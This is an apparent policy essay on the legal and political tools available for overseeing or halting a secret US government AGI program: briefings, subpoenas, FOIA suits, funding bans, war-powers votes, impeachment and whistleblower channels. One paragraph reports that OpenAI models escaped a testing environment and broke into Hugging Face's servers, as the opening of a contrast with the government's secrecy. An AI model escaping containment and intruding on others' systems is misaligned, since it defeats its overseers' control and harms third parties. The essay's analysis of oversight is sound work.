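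British law has no equivalent of the American duty to report a covert action before it starts. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine operations mainly after they have ended, and usually only if the prime minister agrees that the matter is of significant national interest. Ministers can also withhold particular information. In 2018 the committee said it had cut short an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it freely question the intelligence officers involved.

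The committee must send each report to the prime minister before giving it to Parliament, and must remove anything the prime minister, after consulting the committee, considers damaging to the agencies' work. Members negotiate these cuts and mark them with asterisks so readers can see where something is missing. The act sets no deadline for the prime minister's review, which allowed Johnson to hold back the Russia report until after the 2019 election.

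The committee might never examine a secret British AGI program. The act covers the three main intelligence agencies, and the committee can examine other intelligence and security work only if a memorandum agreed with the prime minister includes it. A program in the science ministry or a military laboratory could fall outside that memorandum unless the prime minister agreed to add it. The government also did not tell the committee about the Afghan data breach, which was much closer to its usual work. When the court lifted the order on the breach in July 2025, the committee's chair, Lord Beamish, asked why, since the act does not let ministers withhold material from the committee merely because it is classified.

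## How legislators and courts force disclosure

The executive chooses whom to brief, but legislators can demand information it has not offered, and anyone can ask a court to order the release of government records. A member of the minority party can request almost anything, but normally only the majority can make a refusal punishable by law.

### What a single member can do

Any member of Congress can write to a department and publish the letter, but officials have no general duty to answer. In 2017 the Justice Department advised that an individual member, even the senior minority member of a committee, has no authority to conduct oversight unless the chamber or a committee delegates it. Departments sometimes answer anyway because they want goodwill in Congress and dislike bad publicity.

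A 1928 law requires federal agencies to supply information requested by any seven members of the main House oversight committee or any five members of its Senate counterpart. House Democrats used it in 2017 to ask for records about a hotel that Trump's company ran in a federal building. The agency refused, and an appeals court let them sue. They dropped the case in 2023 after the Supreme Court agreed to review it. The Court then vacated the appeals court's ruling, so it is still unclear whether judges would enforce the law.

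Any House member can introduce a resolution of inquiry, which asks the president or directs a department head to provide facts. If the responsible committee does not act within 14 legislative days, the member can try to force a floor vote. The majority can vote the resolution down, and in 2025 House Republicans stopped counting days toward the 14-day deadline for several months.

A senator can place a hold on a nominee by refusing to let the Senate skip the slow steps of confirmation. In 2014 senators threatened to delay the judicial nomination of David Barron, who had written a secret Justice Department memo approving the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda propagandist. The White House let every senator read the memo. It also decided not to appeal a court order, won by The New York Times and the American Civil Liberties Union under the Freedom of Information Act,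 that required it to publish a redacted version. The public read the memo in June 2014, almost three years after the drone strike that killed al-Awlaki and 19 months after re-electing Obama. Holds became weaker in September 2025, when Senate Republicans changed the chamber's procedures to allow a single vote on dozens of lower-level nominees.

### Subpoenas and contempt

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Most House committees let the chair issue one alone, while many Senate committees require a majority vote or the consent of the senior minority member.

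If an official defies a subpoena, the chamber can vote to hold the official in contempt and refer the case to a federal prosecutor, who works for the president. Two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, went to prison in 2024 for defying House subpoenas, but prosecutors charged them after Trump had left office and Joe Biden was president. The Justice Department does not prosecute officials for withholding information if the president has claimed executive privilege over it, which is the right to keep some internal communications confidential. In June 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt over records of a botched gun-trafficking investigation, and his own department declined to prosecute him. The House sued and received thousands of pages of the disputed records in April 2016, a year after Holder left office.

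If a program relies on commercial AI, a committee might do better to subpoena the company, which cannot claim executive privilege and could face prosecution for contempt. But the government can try to stop the company from complying. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the government had asked for the company's help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Ford administration sued to stop it, citing national security. An appeals court twice declined to rule for either branch and told them to negotiate.

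Congress can also write a reporting duty into law and withhold money until the executive complies. The defense policy act for fiscal year 2026 held back a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Such a law needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Its drafters also have to know enough about a program to specify what the executive must report.

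The British House of Commons can act faster when the government lacks a reliable majority. In November 2018 it ordered ministers to publish their full legal advice on the agreement to leave the European Union, but they released only a summary. On December 4 the Commons found them in contempt by 311 votes to 293. The ministers published the full advice the next day, without the involvement of a prosecutor or a court.

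### Freedom-of-information suits

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US federal agency and sue if the agency does not provide them. Agencies normally have 20 working days to respond but often take much longer. Adam Marshall's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (Knight First Amendment Institute) reports that the backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request.

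The Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions, and the first covers properly classified information. In a lawsuit, the agency usually has to produce a "Vaughn index", which describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Since 1974 judges have had clear authority to read classified records privately and decide for themselves, but they usually defer to the agency's prediction of the harm disclosure would cause.

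If a program's existence is secret, an agency can respond to a Freedom of Information Act request by refusing to confirm or deny that it has any records. Courts have accepted this answer since the 1970s, when the CIA gave it about the Glomar Explorer, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Someone who asked for records of a secret AGI program might not even get a list of withheld documents to dispute. The act also does not cover the president's immediate staff.

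A court cannot release a record that nobody made. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of their interactions with AI.

### The undisclosed framework for reviewing frontier AI

A dispute over how the government reviews new AI models has already tested several of these tools. The government has announced that the review scheme exists, so a secret AGI program would be a harder test.

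On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the government would help select. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order did not call for the framework to be classified, and it disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing.

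Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. While restrictions were in place, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the department to explain its legal authority, its technical evaluations and its criteria for imposing restrictions, according to the Office of Representative Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). The department lifted the last restrictions on June 30 after private negotiations.

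On August 3 an unnamed White House official said the framework was finished but would not reveal its contents. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which later opened the main lawsuit, the official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said that this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House planned to share the details only with select companies that might take part. Congress had not seen the framework either, according to the complaint.

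Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration the same day. They asked nine questions, including what legal authority the administration relies on, which officials make the decisions and how a company can appeal (U.S. Senate, 2026). They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. One of the five, Mark Warner, was the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and therefore a member of the Gang of Eight. He had some of the best access in Congress, yet he was using a letter, which any member can send. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two months later, two Democratic senators were asking how far industry had influenced the still-unreleased framework.

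The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. The security argument is strong for keeping the hacking test secret, since a developer or foreign government that knew the test could prepare for it, but weaker for keeping the procedure secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, accepted that officials might have good reasons to classify the test but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

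On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarianism, asked four agencies for the AI testing framework, but not for the classified test. It also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse through which companies share information about software flaws. One White House office replied that it would need more than 20 days, and two departments did not respond to the request for faster handling. Protect Democracy sued on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

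The government's answer came on October 30, four days before the midterm elections. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog post based on the government's letter and index, describes what they were:

- The framework itself was a seven-page document dated July 31.
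- Another seven pages were a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority.
- The other 28 records were emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

The index did not list any terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

The government claimed three exemptions for the framework, including the one for classified information. That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was not classified, though officials may have classified it later. The 2009 order on classification allows this even after someone has requested a record, but only if a senior official takes part. Another of the exemptions protects internal advice and presidential communications. It normally covers discussion before a decision, whereas the framework appears to be the decision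 itself, and officials had discussed it with outside companies. A judge could examine these claims, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on them as of early November.

The lawsuit established the framework's title, date and length, and showed that officials had been approving particular partners. The government took 12 weeks to provide this information, which is fast for such a request, but voters still didn't know the framework's rules when they went to the polls.

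Protect Democracy's complaint contrasts this with a private company's conduct. In July, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups it had invited to investigate, published their own analysis the same day. OpenAI made these disclosures voluntarily, and might not have if Hugging Face had not already known about the attack. The comparison still counts against the assumption that an elected government will be more open than a company.

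The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests AI models, could have been a more independent source for Congress. In October the administration was planning to have three of the center's senior officials report to the White House science and cyber directors, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The official explanation included coordination problems. In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

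Protect Democracy maintains that FOIA covers both directors' offices, so this change alone would not remove the center's work from the act's coverage. But the change gives the White House more influence over what the testers tell Congress, and advice to the president is easier to withhold.

### What changes hands in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They took at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of 435 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). The new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, with Trump still president.

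| Tool | Who can use it | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Any member | No change |
| Holds on nominees | Any senator | No change, but Democrats can also vote nominees down |
| Hearings and subpoenas | Committee majorities, often the chair alone | Pass to Democrats |
| Contempt votes | A majority of either chamber | Pass to Democrats, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute |
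| New reporting duties | Both chambers, plus the president or a two-thirds vote to override a veto | Democrats still need Republican votes or Trump's agreement |
| Freedom-of-information suits | Anyone | No change |

In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), asked its Republican chair for a hearing on AI with the treasury and commerce secretaries. From January a Democratic chair can schedule that hearing, and the committee can subpoena the secretaries if they refuse to come. Democrats could also subpoena the framework from the companies that reviewed it. The administration might sue, as the Ford administration did when Congress subpoenaed AT&T, but it would then have to defend the secrecy in court against a chamber of Congress.

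In this case, Democrats know what to ask for, including the document's date. With a secret AGI program, they would have to start with broad questions and rely on officials to answer honestly. They can count on these powers for only two years, and House subpoenas lapse when each Congress ends. New disclosure rules would take even longer, although *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes several AI bills that Democrats drafted before the election.

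### The Senate's investigation of CIA interrogation

The Senate Intelligence Committee's investigation of CIA detention and interrogation shows what a majority can find out about a secret program by persisting for years. The CIA began using methods such as waterboarding and prolonged sleep deprivation on terrorism suspects in 2002. It briefed the committee's leaders that September, but most members heard about the methods only in September 2006, on the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program.

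In December 2007 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. The Senate Intelligence Committee, by then under Democratic control, sent staff to read the written records of the tapes' contents. The staff reported in February 2009, and in March the committee voted 14–1 to investigate the CIA's whole detention and interrogation program. Republicans withdrew that summer, after the attorney general widened a criminal inquiry into the interrogations. They argued that CIA officers facing possible prosecution would not agree to interviews. Democratic staff continued the investigation using only documents.

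The CIA would not send its files to the Senate, but it let committee staff read them at a secure site in Virginia, on computers it had agreed to keep separate from its own network. The files totaled more than six million pages and, according to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, arrived without an index. She later told the Senate that CIA personnel had removed about 920 documents in 2010 after staff had gained access to them. The White House also withheld about 9,400 documents while it considered whether to claim executive privilege, and the committee never received them.

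In December 2012 the committee approved a report of more than 6,700 pages by 9 votes to 6, with one Republican in favor. The CIA took six months to respond. It accepted some criticisms but disputed the main conclusion, that the harsh methods had not produced useful intelligence. Republicans complained that the investigators had not interviewed anyone involved. That is a weakness, though the CIA's messages and emails from the time are in some ways better evidence than officers' recollections years later.

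In January 2014 CIA officers searched the committee's side of the computer system because they suspected its staff had obtained an internal CIA review they were not supposed to have. When Feinstein accused the agency of this in a Senate speech in March, its director, John Brennan, denied that it had hacked Senate computers. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologized. The agency had also reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. The department declined to pursue either side, and a CIA review board later cleared the five employees.

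The committee had voted 11–3 in April 2014 to seek publication of the report's summary and conclusions. It asked the president to declassify the text instead of using the Senate's own procedure for releasing secrets, and the White House let the CIA lead the review. The version returned in August had almost 15 percent of the text blacked out, and Feinstein refused to publish it until the administration restored more. The committee released about 500 pages on December 9, 2014. In them, it found that the CIA had held at least 119 detainees, 26 of them wrongfully, and had repeatedly misled Congress and the White House.

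Democrats had lost the Senate a month earlier and were due to give up the chair in January. The new Republican chair, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full report, so he would probably not have published the summary. Democrats also needed a long majority, because the investigation took almost six of the eight years they held the Senate, from 2007 to 2015. The president during the investigation had already ended the program and had little reason to defend it. A committee investigating a sitting president's secret AGI program would not have that advantage.

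The full report is still secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued for it under FOIA, but in 2016 an appeals court ruled that it belonged to Congress, which the act does not cover. The published summary gave voters a detailed account 12 years after the interrogations began and almost six years after Bush left office. An investigation that started in January 2027 and took as long as this one would publish its findings in October 2032.

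## How Congress can stop a program it knows about

If most members of Congress know what a secret AGI program is doing and want to end it, they could pass a law that bans spending on it or forbids certain uses. They could also refuse it new money, impeach the president or, if the armed forces are using it in combat, vote to withdraw those forces. These methods need very different numbers of votes.

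### The votes each method needs

The president can veto a ban, and Congress can override the veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can therefore block the override and let the program continue.

| Method | House votes | Senate votes | Can the president block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on spending or on certain uses | 218 | 60 to end debate, then a majority | Yes, by veto |
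| The same ban over a veto | 290 | 67 | No |
| Withdrawal order under the War Powers Resolution, without the president's signature | 218 | 51 | No, but presidents treat it as non-binding |
| Impeachment and removal | 218 | 67 | No |
| Refusing new money | 218 are enough alone | 41 are enough alone | No |

Through 2024, Congress had overridden 112 of about 1,500 regular vetoes, or roughly 7 percent. If Democrats hold 54 Senate seats and 255 House seats in January 2027, they will need 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto.

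A law against particular uses, such as spying on Americans, might win more votes than a ban on the whole program, because members who want the technology could support it. It would also be easier to evade than a spending ban, which leaves accounts that an auditor can check, because a limit on use depends on how officials interpret it in secret. In 2005 the Senate voted 90–9 to prohibit cruel treatment of detainees. President George W. Bush signed the bill but said he would interpret it in line with his powers as commander in chief. His administration was already relying on secret legal advice to justify its warrantless wiretapping.

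Congress used to have an easier method, the "legislative veto". A law could give the executive a power but let one or both chambers cancel a particular use of it by simple majority, without the president's agreement. Starting in the 1930s, Congress wrote such vetoes into what Powell (1983), in *INS v. Chadha*, called "literally hundreds of statutes".

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, the attorney general had suspended his deportation, and the House had voted to cancel the suspension. The Court ruled for Chadha, 7 to 2. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House's vote changed a person's legal rights and was therefore legislation, which both chambers must pass and send to the president. Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* summarizes Justice Byron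 White's dissent, which argued that modern government needed more flexibility than this to keep the branches in balance.

Before *Chadha*, Congress could have authorized an AGI program and let 218 House members cancel particular uses of it. Now, if the president objected, canceling a use would take 290 House members and 67 senators. Congress can still keep some of that power by authorizing a program for only a year or two, so that its supporters have to find the votes to renew it.

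### Money that runs out

Congress can stop a program by not renewing its annual funding. Much of the government's money expires each September 30. A majority in either chamber can refuse to renew a program's funding, and 41 senators can block renewal by refusing to end debate. The president cannot veto such a refusal because Congress has not passed a bill.

Because a secret program is funded through a huge bill, its opponents must remove the money in committee, defend that decision in talks with the other chamber, and risk a veto of the whole bill. But a president who vetoes it risks shutting down part of the government. In June 1973 President Nixon vetoed a spending bill that would have ended the American bombing of Cambodia, and the House fell 35 votes short of overriding him. Congress then added the ban to other bills needed to keep the government running, and Nixon accepted a cutoff date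 of August 15, when the bombing stopped.

If Congress refuses new money, the government can also still spend what Congress has already granted. In July 2025, Congress gave the Pentagon about $150 billion, available until September 2029. During the government shutdown that October, the administration paid troops with about $8 billion meant for military research, and it accepted $130 million from a private donor for the same purpose. Some budget experts thought this was illegal, but few legislators wanted to stop soldiers' pay.

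Software is also easy to move and rename. In 2003 Congress cut off funds for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program to search large collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. The public law closed the office, but a classified annex let some of its tools continue for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that parts of the program had moved to a research group at the National Security Agency under new names. Congress had permitted some of this, but most members and nearly all voters had reason to think the program had ended.

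### The Boland Amendments and Iran-Contra

Total Information Awareness began under John Poindexter, who had been President Reagan's national security adviser when the White House evaded a much stricter funding ban. That ban was one of a series of limits on US support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The limits were named after Edward Boland, the Democratic chair of the House Intelligence Committee. In December 1982 Congress barred the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money for the purpose of overthrowing Nicaragua's government. The administration kept paying the contras and said its purpose was to stop weapons reaching guerrillas in El Salvador.

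Congress closed this gap in October 1984. The new ban barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from spending money with the purpose or the effect of supporting the contras' fighting. Congress put the ban in a bill that funded much of the government, and Reagan signed it less than a month before voters re-elected him.

Reagan told his advisers to keep the contras together "body and soul" and to stay within the law. Lawrence Walsh's Office of the Independent Counsel, which later investigated and prosecuted the affair, called these "two virtually incompatible objectives". The staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office, took over support for the contras and argued that the ban did not cover them. Saudi Arabia gave $32 million, more than the $24 million Congress had let the government spend on the contras in the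 previous fiscal year. Private American donors gave millions more. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the council's staff, and his associates diverted at least $3.8 million from the secret arms sales to Iran.

When suspicious members of Congress asked, Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, assured them in 1985 that the staff was obeying the ban. North repeated the assurance to members of the House Intelligence Committee in August 1986. In a report excerpted by the Los Angeles Times (1987), congressional investigators later contrasted the administration's public promise to observe the "letter and spirit" of the ban with its secret direction of the contras' war.

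The scheme was exposed by accident. On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane full of weapons and captured an American crew member. A month later, the Lebanese magazine published its story about Iran, and in late November Justice Department officials found a memo in North's office that described the diversion. The ban had lasted only until October 1986, according to the *Executive Summary, Final Report of the Independent Counsel for Iran/Contra Matters* (Walsh, 1993). By then Congress had approved $100 million in new aid.

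Prosecutors charged 14 people and convicted 11, according to the Office of the Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions*. Only one defendant went to prison, for tax crimes. Appeals courts overturned the convictions of North and Poindexter because their testimony to Congress, given under a promise of immunity, might have tainted their trials. A case against a CIA officer ended when the first Bush administration refused to declassify evidence. Bush's pardons in December 1992 ended two more cases before trial. Walsh called the pardons a "grave disservice to the citizens of this country", according to the National Security Archive.

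Nobody was convicted of breaking the Boland Amendment, which carried no criminal penalty of its own. Most convictions in the Iran-Contra affair were for lying, withholding information or financial offenses. Congress did not impeach Reagan, although the Office of the Independent Counsel concluded that the affair resulted from his own policies, not from a "cabal of zealots" on his staff.

The ban did keep the contras out of the CIA's and the Pentagon's budgets, and it forced the White House into an improvised operation that eventually failed. But it controlled only public money, and the White House found other money within months. Just as Saudi Arabia funded the contras, a cooperative AI company could supply a secret AGI program with a model it had already paid to build. A ban would therefore need to cover gifts and free services, and to state explicitly that it applies to White House staff.

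### The 2026 votes on the Iran war

The evidence from 2026 concerns a war, which could not be kept secret. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over Nixon's veto in 1973, requires presidents to end unauthorized hostilities within 60 days. It also lets Congress order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which needs the approval of both chambers but not the president's signature. Most lawyers think *Chadha* made such orders unenforceable, though no court has decided the point and the advocacy group Demand Progress maintains that they are binding. Congress can instead pass a joint resolution, which can become law, but the president can veto it.

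The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, without authorization from Congress. In March, both chambers rejected resolutions to stop the war, as JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026) reported. The House narrowly rejected another in April, according to AP's *House rejects effort to withdraw U.S. forces from Iran war* (2026). A further House resolution also failed, on a 212–212 tie (News From The States, 2026).

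A few Republicans changed sides as the war in Iran became less popular and ran past the 60-day limit (Anderson, *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, 2026). On June 23 the Senate adopted a concurrent resolution that the House had already passed. The absence of two Republicans helped (Roll Call, *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran*, 2026). No such resolution had passed both chambers since 1973 (The Standard, *Congress backed an Iran war powers resolution*).

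| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Senate | 47–53 | Rejected |
| March | House | 212–219 | Rejected |
| April 16 | House | 213–214 | Rejected |
| May 19 | Senate | 50–47 | Joint resolution released from committee |
| June 3 | House | 215–208 | Concurrent resolution adopted |
| June 23 | Senate | 50–48 | Same concurrent resolution adopted |
| July 23 | House | 214–208 | New resolution adopted |
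| July 23 | Senate | 47–49 | Separate measure blocked |
| September 15 | House | 220–204 | Third resolution adopted |
| September 24 | Senate | 49–50 | Rejected |

The White House called the June resolution unconstitutional and not binding, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The resolution passed during a ceasefire, but Trump soon declared the ceasefire over and resumed the bombing. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* reports that the administration seemed to treat the new strikes as a separate conflict with its own 60-day limit. The fighting had spread to the Red Sea by July 23, the day of the two votes covered in Zengerle's (2026) *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers*.

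Even the largest of these majorities was far from the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In the September House vote, supporters needed 283 of the 424 votes cast and fell 63 short (CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time* (2026)). The Senate majority in June was 16 votes short. Nine days after the House vote, the Senate rejected another measure, which had gained only one new Republican supporter (CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026)).

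In exit polls for the midterms, 62 percent of voters called the Iran war a mistake and 74 percent called it a major factor in their vote, according to Reason's *How Democrats can stop the Iran War now* (2026). The war was still going on three weeks after the election. In *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026), Anderson expects that the new Democratic majorities will have to wait for bills that Trump needs, and will probably need some Republican votes even then.

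Trump needs such bills. In July the House passed the annual defense policy bill by only 216–212, instead of the usual large majority, because most Democrats opposed it over the war (MS NOW's *Democrats turn annual defense bill into a vote on Trump’s Iran war* (2026)). On the same day, a $95 billion budget plan that included money for the war passed by 216–214 (AP's *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war* (2026)). This approach worked for Trump's opponents in his first term. He vetoed a joint resolution to end American involvement in Yemen's civil war, but Congress later put some limits into defense bills that he signed.

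The resolutions may also matter in court. Judges usually avoid disputes over war powers, but Anderson points out that some have suggested they would step in if Congress had formally opposed the president. Hurowitz (2026) reports in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War* that a private group has already sued to have the war declared unconstitutional.

A secret AGI program would put less pressure on Congress than this war did, since it might cause no American deaths and no rise in fuel prices. Refusing to fund it would be easier in one respect, because no member would have to explain a vote against soldiers in the field. But the War Powers Resolution would rarely apply, because it covers armed forces in hostilities. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that even months of air strikes on Libya were not hostilities. Training a model would not be hostilities either, and a president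 could say the same of a cyberattack.

### Removing or prosecuting the president

From January 2027, House Democrats could impeach Trump without any Republican votes, but removing him would require the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate has tried three presidents in four trials and convicted none. It came within one vote of convicting Andrew Johnson in 1868. In February 2021, it tried Trump over the January 6 attack on the Capitol, which many of the senators had fled. Fifty-seven voted to convict, 10 short of the number needed. Seven of them were Republicans, the most senators who have ever voted to convict a president of their own party.

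The threat of removal worked against Nixon, who resigned in August 1974 after his tape recordings proved that he had obstructed an investigation. A secret program might leave equally damning records, but they would be classified. The Senate could hear them in closed session, but senators would then have to defend removing a president without telling voters all their reasons. After a removal, the vice president would inherit the program and could continue it.

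The Supreme Court's 6–3 decision in *Trump v. United States* made it harder to prosecute presidents after they leave office. Official acts outside a president's core powers are presumed immune, and to overcome that presumption prosecutors must show that a charge would not intrude on the functions of the executive branch. They may not ask a court to consider the president's motives, and they generally cannot use immune acts as evidence of other crimes. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who ordered a military unit to assassinate a rival would be immune, and the majority accused the dissenters of fearmongering.

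A funding ban might still weaken a president's defense against prosecution. The Court reserved absolute immunity for powers that Congress cannot regulate. Congress can regulate spending, so a president who knowingly evaded a ban might have only the weaker, presumptive immunity. Aides have neither kind, but a president can pardon them. Most federal crimes must be charged within five years, and that period could end before anyone outside the program learned of the crime.

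### Whether law or politics restrains presidents

The failure of the Iran resolutions fits the argument that law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make in *The Executive Unbound* (2011). They argue that law restrains modern presidents very little, because Congress and the courts act too slowly and know too little to control them. In their view, presidents hold back mainly because they need public support and want people to believe them. They think these political restraints work well enough that fears of dictatorship are exaggerated.

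Jack Goldsmith, who in 2003 and 2004 ran the Justice Department office that advises presidents on the law, gives law more credit. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argues that presidents faced unusually effective checks after September 11, 2001. Courts ruled against Bush on the detention and trial of terrorism suspects, inspectors general investigated their own agencies, and journalists and human rights lawyers exposed what they could. Goldsmith thinks these checks changed Bush's policies so much that Obama could keep many of them.

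The Iran war supports Posner and Vermeule's view of law, but not their confidence in politics. Voters knew about the war, disliked it and punished the president's party, but the war continued. Politics should restrain a president even less when voters don't know what the president is doing. Posner and Vermeule partly answer this by arguing that the public will distrust claims it can't check, so presidents have reason to reveal information or accept outside monitors. But presidents have that reason only when they need the public's trust, and they don't need it for a program the public has never heard of.

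Goldsmith's account fits a secret program better, because some of the checks he describes worked in secret. He was one of the Justice Department leaders whose threat to resign in March 2004 led Bush to change the warrantless wiretapping program, 21 months before the public heard of it. Their objection was legal, but it worked partly because mass resignations in an election year would have caused a political scandal.

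It also depended on officials who knew about the program and were willing to oppose the president. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. The next month the administration removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. A president who planned to misuse a secret AGI program could first fill such posts with loyal people, and Congress could do little without a Senate majority willing to reject the replacements.

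## Leaks and whistleblowers

Officials may ignore a duty to report, and a subpoena helps only a committee that knows what to ask for, so formal checks on a secret program often start with an insider who talks. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the government's interception of international communications because the lawyers, journalists and activists who had sued could not prove that it affected them. That June, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, gave journalists many classified documents. One was a court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' phone records, a practice Senator Wyden had hinted at for two years. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could now sue. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled the phone records collection unlawful, and Congress voted to end it the next month.

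### The lawful route to Congress

Intelligence employees and contractors may not give classified information to a reporter, but since 1998 the law has given them a way to take it to Congress. They first go to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from the inside.

1. The employee files a complaint with the inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible and raises an "urgent concern".
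3. If so, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first notify the director and follow the director's instructions for doing so securely.

An "urgent concern" is a serious abuse, breach of the law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about such an activity, or retaliation against someone who reported such a problem. Differences of opinion about public policy do not count, so an engineer who thought a secret AGI program was reckless but legal might have no urgent concern to report. A program run from the White House might not count as an intelligence activity, and the White House has no inspector general.

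The director of national intelligence and the heads of the CIA and the Pentagon can each stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, though they must tell Congress. They can also delay sending a complaint to Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence consulted the Justice Department, which advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, and he let the seven-day deadline for sending it to Congress pass. The intelligence committees learned that the complaint existed because Atkinson wrote to them. The House impeached Trump that December, and Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

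In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide which whistleblower complaints count as urgent, but it left the director of national intelligence in charge of the security instructions for taking a complaint to Congress. In May 2025 an intelligence official filed a complaint accusing Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, of restricting a highly classified report for political reasons. The acting inspector general did not find the allegation credible, so the official needed instructions from Gabbard's office to approach Congress. The Gang of Eight received a redacted copy of the complaint only in February 2026, after The Wall Street Journal reported the delay. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless, and she said nobody had told her until December 2025 that she had to issue instructions.

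### Inspectors general since January 2025

The route also depends on inspectors general who are willing to defy the administration. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including those for the Defense, State and Energy departments. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, and Trump gave neither. A judge found the dismissals unlawful that September but declined to reinstate the officials because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. A week later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officers that there would be "no more anonymous complaints" in the Pentagon's inspector general process.

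The Senate has since confirmed Trump's choices for several of the vacant posts, including Christopher Fox, who became inspector general for the intelligence agencies in October 2025. A president's nominee may still do the job properly, and Fox did deliver the Gabbard complaint to Congress. But every inspector general now knows that a president can break the removal law with few consequences. The incoming Democratic majority in the Senate can't undo these confirmations.

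### Staff of AI companies

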